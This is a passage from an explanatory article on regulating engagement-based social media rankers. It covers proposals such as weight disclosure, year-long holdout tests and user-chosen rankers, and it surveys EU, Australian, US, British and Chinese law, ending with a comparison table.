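Moehring and colleagues would let platforms choose their inputs but require them to publish what they use and how much weight each input gets. In the disclosures they compared, only TikTok and Snap gave any information on the relative importance of signals, and both ranked engagement highest. They also want platforms to publish the metrics used to evaluate the teams that build recommenders. The few metrics that affect employees' pay show what a company is trying to achieve better than the thousands of others it may track.

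Disclosure takes little effort and gives researchers a record of when a ranker changed. Its effect on toxicity depends entirely on how other people use the information. Some will use it to gain reach, as when a marketing agency turned X's August weights into a guide for its readers. To protect trade secrets, Moehring and colleagues would let platforms report only which quarter of the list each weight falls in. They also recommend audits, because a company could publish one set of team targets and base bonuses on another. Reporting only quarters could hide important changes. If replies stayed in the top quarter after X's cut, the published entry wouldn't change, even though the influence of replies fell by more than half in the example above.

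### Year-long tests of what users value

*Better Feeds* proposes requiring platforms to run long-term holdout experiments. Each year, a platform would freeze the design of its service for a random group of users for at least 12 months, while everyone else received the usual updates. It would then publish how the groups compared on satisfaction, well-being and the share of people still using the service. The platform would therefore have to disclose when changes that raised clicks in the short term drove people away over the longer term.

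Such tests could detect effects that short trials miss. In the earlier example, toxic posts raised monthly departures from 2% to 2.2%. After 12 months, 78.5% of users would remain in the group with the lower departure rate and 76.6% in the group with the higher rate. With 10,000 people in each group, that gap is more than three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

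A platform could cheat by letting the frozen version decay, for example by not retraining its models, so that the updated version looks better. Moehring and colleagues want an independent auditor to check for this. Two other problems are harder to solve. The test compares this year's ranker with last year's, so if both reward angry replies, it can't measure the effect of rewarding them. Like the shorter trials, the test can't detect changes in how people write, because both groups read the same authors.

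Moehring and colleagues define "long-term user value" by users' considered preferences and aspirations, so it isn't the same as civility. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences suggest that a person can sincerely value a feed that insults somebody else.

### Safer defaults

*Safe by Default*, a 2024 briefing that Szymielewicz drafted for the campaign network People vs Big Tech, proposes turning off behavioural profiling unless the user asks for it. The default feed would use only the interests people declare and their explicit feedback, such as "show me less". It would favour credible sources and posts that appeal to users who differ from one another. The briefing also calls for limits on resharing and an end to infinite scroll.

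Defaults matter because they apply to everyone who never changes their settings, which is most people. The eSafety Commissioner cites a survey by the British regulator Ofcom in which only 26% of users said they had ever used content controls.

The same figure is a problem for the proposal, because a feed that depends on explicit feedback has little data if few people give any. A new user who ticks "football" and gives no other feedback will get a feed based on one word. The briefing's bridging signals also require the platform to know how users differ. It usually learns that from their behaviour, so it might have to keep profiling people to run a feed that isn't supposed to profile them. The briefing acknowledges that its measures could cause new harms and need testing first. Some related testing has begun. In an article for the Social Science Research Council, researchers describe working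 with Meta employees on a version of Facebook's ranking that responds to volunteers' direct feedback.

### Letting users choose another ranker

Szymielewicz doubts that platforms will reform themselves and wants the law to make them open their feeds to competing rankers. The state would then not have to decide what a good feed looks like. Users could choose a ranker from a newspaper, a university or a church, and switch if they were dissatisfied. Ranker providers that depend on attracting users would also have a reason to satisfy them, which a platform with no close rivals may lack.

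Letting users choose a ranker would probably do more to help people who dislike hostility than to reduce hostility overall. Users who most like toxic posts could choose a ranker that supplies them. If most users kept the platform's default, authors would keep writing posts to suit it. Extra controls can also change how people use existing ones. In Ofcom research that the eSafety Commissioner cites, making a "hide post" button easier to find led people to hide more posts but to block and report less. A platform that relies on reports to find abuse could then remove less of it.

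### Limits on measured outcomes

The Verfassungsblog article suggests that, for now, it may be more feasible to hold platforms responsible for their systems' results than for the systems' internal logic. For instance, a regulator might require that the share of toxic posts in a ranked feed be at most 25% higher than in a chronological feed. The platform could use any inputs, but it couldn't get around the rule by swapping one for another.

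To enforce a limit on the amplification of toxic posts, a regulator would have to measure the feed instead of inspecting the ranker, which is also difficult. Morosini and colleagues estimated X's amplification of toxic posts at 39%, with a confidence interval from 14% to 70%. On that evidence, a regulator couldn't have shown that X had broken a 25% limit. Data from the platform would narrow the interval, and Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms outside the United States, whose free-speech law is stricter, publish representative samples of the public posts that people see in a typical session. But the regulator would still have to choose a classifier, and the platform would have a strong incentive to satisfy it. The platform could demote everyone who swears, including friends joking with each other, while leaving politely worded contempt at the top. It could even meet the limit by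 recommending more hostile accounts to follow, because that would make the chronological baseline, against which amplification is measured, more toxic. A limit on the absolute number of toxic posts people see would prevent this, but it would also hold the platform responsible for insults that users had chosen to follow.

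## What does the law already require?

No general law in the European Union, Australia or the United States forbids platforms to rank adults' feeds by predicted engagement. EU law requires the largest platforms to explain how their rankers work, offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and reduce serious risks. The duty to reduce risks could cover what a ranker is trained to predict. Australia has just passed a law under which people over 16 will choose their default feed. New York and California restrict personalized feeds, but only for minors. China has the most explicit ban on a ranking input.

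### Europe: an explanation and a second feed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires nearly all online platforms to set out in their terms the "main parameters" of their recommenders, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

A platform can probably comply with Article 27 by describing its ranking factors in words, without publishing their weights. If X's terms had said that it considers how likely a user is to reply, that statement would have stayed true when X more than halved the reply weight. Article 27 therefore covers only disclosure, which can be fairly general.

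Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. That version can still rank content by overall popularity, and platforms can keep the profiled feed as the default. Szymielewicz reports that none of the very large platforms has made the alternative its default. Few users pick it, which lets platforms argue that people prefer engagement ranking.

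Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but kept switching users back to the profiled one. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to respect the choices of users in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal. Under the ruling, the feed a user chooses must stay the default, but users who never change the setting still get the profiled feed.

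### Can the EU make a platform change its ranker?

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act could cover toxic posts even when they are legal, because legal posts can still contribute to "systemic risks" such as harm to civic discourse, fundamental rights or mental well-being. The largest platforms must assess every year how their services, including their recommenders, contribute to these risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, and Article 35 lists adapting the recommender as one option.

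The law lets a platform propose its own remedy. The platform might comply by dropping one of the ranker's inputs, changing a training target or lowering a weight, or it might hire more moderators and leave the ranker unchanged. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the measures are inadequate, but the Commission would first have to show that the ranker creates a serious risk. That would be hard to do from outside audits alone.

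Szymielewicz argues that such changes are practical because Facebook has made them before. Around the 2020 US election, it introduced dozens of temporary measures, including one that moved posts down in proportion to how likely they were to contain hate speech or incite violence. The episode shows that a platform can alter its ranker quickly. But she points out that outsiders still know little about what Facebook changed or what effect it had, so the episode is weaker evidence that the changes work.

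According to Szymielewicz, civil-society groups found that the first risk assessments under the DSA recycled old material and concentrated on content moderation, with little about design. Article 40 could supply better evidence, because it lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risk. A researcher could, for example, request data on how many people each account reached before and after a change of weights. In February 2026, Szymielewicz described both this mechanism and the independent audits under Article 37 as being at a very early stage.

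She also suggests a quicker route under Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. She argues that a ranker may be manipulative if it exploits impulsive behaviour and gives people no real way to state their considered preferences. This stretches the article, which is about how a platform designs its interface. The order of posts is arguably part of the interface, but the Commission would win a case about a hidden setting much more easily than one about a training target.

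### The cases against X, TikTok and Meta

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for violations unrelated to ranking: misleading blue check marks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data.

Another part of the investigation does concern the ranker. In January 2025, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and ordered it to preserve records of changes for the rest of the year. A year later, the Commission extended the investigation to cover X's move to a ranker based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI.

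The Commission has come closer to challenging engagement ranking itself in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok would need to change the basic design of the service. The concern was compulsive use, so TikTok could address it with enforced breaks and still rank hostile videos as before. Giving viewing time less weight in the ranking might help with both problems.

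A separate case concerns Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, became a front-runner with the help of a huge TikTok campaign. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated accounts from exploiting its recommender. Szymielewicz expects the case to test how far a recommender's design can count as a source of harm. When she wrote, the investigation was still open, and nobody outside TikTok knew whether the company had changed its ranker since the election.

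The DSA's duties can conflict, as the investigation of Meta that began in April 2024 shows. In part, the Commission questioned Meta's policy of ranking political content lower in its feeds. Political posts are often angry, so showing fewer of them might reduce hostility, but it might also harm the public debate that the DSA is supposed to protect. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

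The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could deal with addictive and manipulative design, and consulted the public on it in 2025. The DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption, so the new act is unlikely to bind any platform soon.

An Irish bill would go much further than the DSA. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) proposes to ban recommenders on video-sharing platforms for anyone under 18 or of unknown age. Adults would have to opt in before a platform could recommend videos based on profiling or sensitive personal data. The bill comes from a small left-wing party, and even if it passed, platforms could argue that the DSA leaves member states no room for extra rules on the subject.

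### The French criminal inquiry

French prosecutors have taken the unusual step of investigating X's algorithm under criminal law. The Paris prosecutor opened the investigation in July 2025 after complaints that January, one of them from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel. The suspected offences were tampering with the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for questioning. By then the inquiry also covered material produced by Grok.

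X refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm. It also objected publicly to two experts who it said would analyse the data, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi. Both had co-written the French Twitter simulation study with a third researcher. X accused Chavalarias of campaigning against the platform. Panahi denied any involvement in the investigation, and X's statement alone doesn't establish what role either man had.

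The objection to Chavalarias has some merit, because he helped launch a campaign that encouraged people to leave X. A court would want an expert without that history. But whether the simulation's results are right depends on the model and the data, not on his campaigning.

The inquiry may not settle much about ranking in general. The offences resemble hacking, and it isn't obvious that a company can unlawfully tamper with its own system. Even a conviction would concern particular acts at X and would not establish which signals other platforms may use.

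### Australia: choosing the default

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), a report from the Associated Press. The government had published a draft in September. It introduced the bill in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026).

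The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) sets out a plan to require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed of either personalized recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. This is narrower than a way to switch off the algorithm, which is how some coverage presents the law. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the choice would be for people over 16 and that platforms would have to respect it.

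The second option needn't be chronological. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), it determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the platform orders them. A platform could therefore show only posts from followed accounts and still put those most likely to provoke a reply at the top. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranker changed which values people saw even among posts from followed accounts. The option would keep out insults from strangers, but a user who follows one abusive commentator and fifty polite friends might still see the commentator first.

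The plan also relies heavily on a notification. Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, with recommendations off until a user asked for them. The government's announcement describes two choices but doesn't specify what happens to users who dismiss the notification. If they keep the recommended feed, the law will mainly change the feeds of people who already care how their feeds work.

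None of these changes has reached users yet. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in its September draft, would let the minister require specified services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends, but it does not itself require a feed button. GeekRadar reports that the government is consulting on the rules that would define users' choice of feed, and that the wider duty takes effect after 12 months. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, so the duty's future could be in doubt within a few months of taking effect.

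### What the Australian duty reaches

In the September draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can use any information associated with a user's account to select material and then display that material. Read literally, this includes a chronological feed, because the list of accounts somebody follows is information associated with their account. Because the definition depends on account information, a page of the country's most-shared posts would fall outside it if everyone saw the same page.

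The draft bars recommender features on social media for children under 16. It also bars "feedback features", which show users how many people have viewed or engaged with their posts. Australia's social media minimum age rules use similar categories. The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* lists recommenders, endless feeds and visible like counts among the features that define a restricted platform.

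Hiding like counts could make it harder for authors to learn which posts get likes, though a ranker could still use them. The draft applies this only to children, while much of the evidence that likes encourage outrage comes from adult Twitter users.

For adults, the duty to provide a safe environment mostly does not cover ordinary toxicity. The draft's list of "seriously harmful" material includes explicit threats of violence and conduct intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual. A post calling everyone who cycles to work an idiot fits neither category. Children get broader protection, which covers abuse, harassment, bullying and posts that encourage hostility towards women. In a commentary on the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the duty was also unlikely to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights, which are central to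 the DSA.

The risk assessments may affect rankers more than the feed choice does. Under the draft, a provider must write one at least every year, and another before any change that could introduce new risks. In each, it must identify the design features that create a risk and record how well it expects its countermeasures to work, and why. A platform that planned to quadruple the reward for replies might therefore have to record beforehand how it expected the change to affect threats and harassment. It would have to keep the document for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

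Under the draft, the Commissioner can order a platform to take "specified action" if she reasonably believes it is failing in its duty. That could include changing a training target or a weight, although neither appears in the draft. The duty covers only what is "reasonably practicable", and the platform can argue that a remedy costs far more than the risk justifies.

The penalties are large enough for companies to take seriously. The government had proposed a maximum of A$109.2 million. The Greens secured a higher limit for large companies, 5% of worldwide turnover, in return for their votes. This limit exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes about A$2.2 billion.

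The US ambassador, David Brat, objected that such penalties for vaguely defined harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The objection is weak against the feed choice, which removes no posts, but more serious against the duty of care. The draft lets the minister add to the list of seriously harmful material by regulation, after taking the Commissioner's advice, so a cautious platform might demote anything that seemed likely to be added.

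### American limits on feeds for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define the term by the feed's inputs, roughly as a feed of user-generated posts that the platform selects or prioritizes using information associated with the user or the user's device.

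The state laws make exceptions, including one for posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, provided the platform doesn't use other personal information to order them. That condition closes the gap in Australia's plan, because a platform couldn't use a teenager's past behaviour to rank posts from the accounts they follow. The state laws come close to banning the use of personal profiles to rank posts for minors, but they still allow ranking by popularity, such as how many people have shared each post.

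New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her office published draft rules in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law, SB 976, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand. It held that whether a recommender expresses anything depends on the facts about each platform, so NetChoice couldn't argue the point on behalf of all its members. The court blocked a separate provision on like counts. From 1 January 2027, SB 976 requires platforms to check users' ages instead of acting only when they know that a user is a minor.

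### Is an engagement ranker a form of speech?

The appeals court was working around a question the Supreme Court had left open. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the justices considered laws from Texas and Florida that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online.

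Much of this depends on whether a ranking weight expresses the company's judgment or only responds to users. Every prediction in Twitter's 2023 formula was about user behaviour, so a state could argue that the ranker merely responded to its users. Twitter could answer that its staff decided a reply was worth 27 likes, and that this was a judgment about what kind of conversation the site should have. Twitter's documentation supports the state's argument more, because it describes engineers tuning the weights to the platform's metrics.

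Few platforms rank by user behaviour alone. They also demote spam, borderline posts and material that breaks their rules. A platform that penalizes insults can more plausibly claim that its ranking is expressive than one that promotes whatever gets clicks, so it may have more protection against regulation. Protecting platforms that have standards would be reasonable, but a company could also add a token content rule to strengthen its position in court.

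If the First Amendment does protect a ranker, courts will be hardest on rules that single out speech for its content. A cap on the share of toxic posts would do this, and would probably fail. A restriction on using viewing time or share counts as inputs to the ranker would apply to posts regardless of what they say, so a state would have a better chance of defending it. This is an argument for regulating inputs even if rules about results would reduce toxicity more.

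Platforms also take a risk when they call their rankers speech. US law generally protects them from liability for what users post. In August 2024, another federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that this immunity didn't cover TikTok's own recommendations. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a dangerous challenge. If more courts follow the court's reasoning, the argument that protects platforms from regulators may expose them to lawsuits over what they recommend.

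### Rules on inputs in Britain and China

In Britain, the regulator Ofcom's children's code under the Online Safety Act has been in force since July 2025. Under it, services with risky recommenders should make harmful material, including abuse and hate, less prominent in children's feeds. Large services should also let children give negative feedback on what they are shown, which adds an input to the recommender.

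China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid services from recording keywords from illegal or "harmful" information among a user's interests, or using them as labels for choosing what to show. Services must also let users switch off personalization and delete the labels assigned to them. The state decides what counts as harmful, so the rule serves censorship as well as safety. As with other bans on inputs, services can use substitutes, because a model can learn the same interests from clicks.

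### The rules side by side

Where the table gives a date, the status is as of that date.

| Rule | What it reaches | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Disclosure of the main ranking criteria | Users of most online platforms in the EU | In force |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Potentially inputs, targets and weights, through the duty to reduce risks | Users of very large platforms and the wider public | In force; preliminary findings against TikTok, February 2026 |
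| DSA, Article 38 | An alternative feed without profiling, not the default | Users of very large platforms | In force; Dutch order to respect users' choices, October 2025 |
| DSA, Article 40 | Disclosure to regulators and researchers | The public, indirectly | In force; vetted access at an early stage, February 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Possibly addictive and manipulative design | EU consumers | Planned |
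| French inquiry into X | Alleged tampering and data extraction | The public | Offices searched, February 2026 |
| Irish recommender bill | Recommenders for minors; profiling as a default for adults | Users of video-sharing platforms | Bill, January 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Choice of default; risk assessments; possible orders to change design | Over-16s for the feed choice; everyone for the duty | Passed 25 November 2026; duty starts after 12 months; feed rules under consultation |
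| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personal inputs | Under-18s without parental consent | Draft rules, September 2025 |
| California's SB 976 | Personal inputs | Under-18s without parental consent | Feed limits survived appeal, September 2025; age checks due January 2027 |
| Britain's children's code | Prominence of harmful posts; negative feedback as an input | Under-18s | In force since July 2025 |
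| China's recommendation rules | Banned keywords as inputs; option to switch off personalization | All users | In force since March 2022 |
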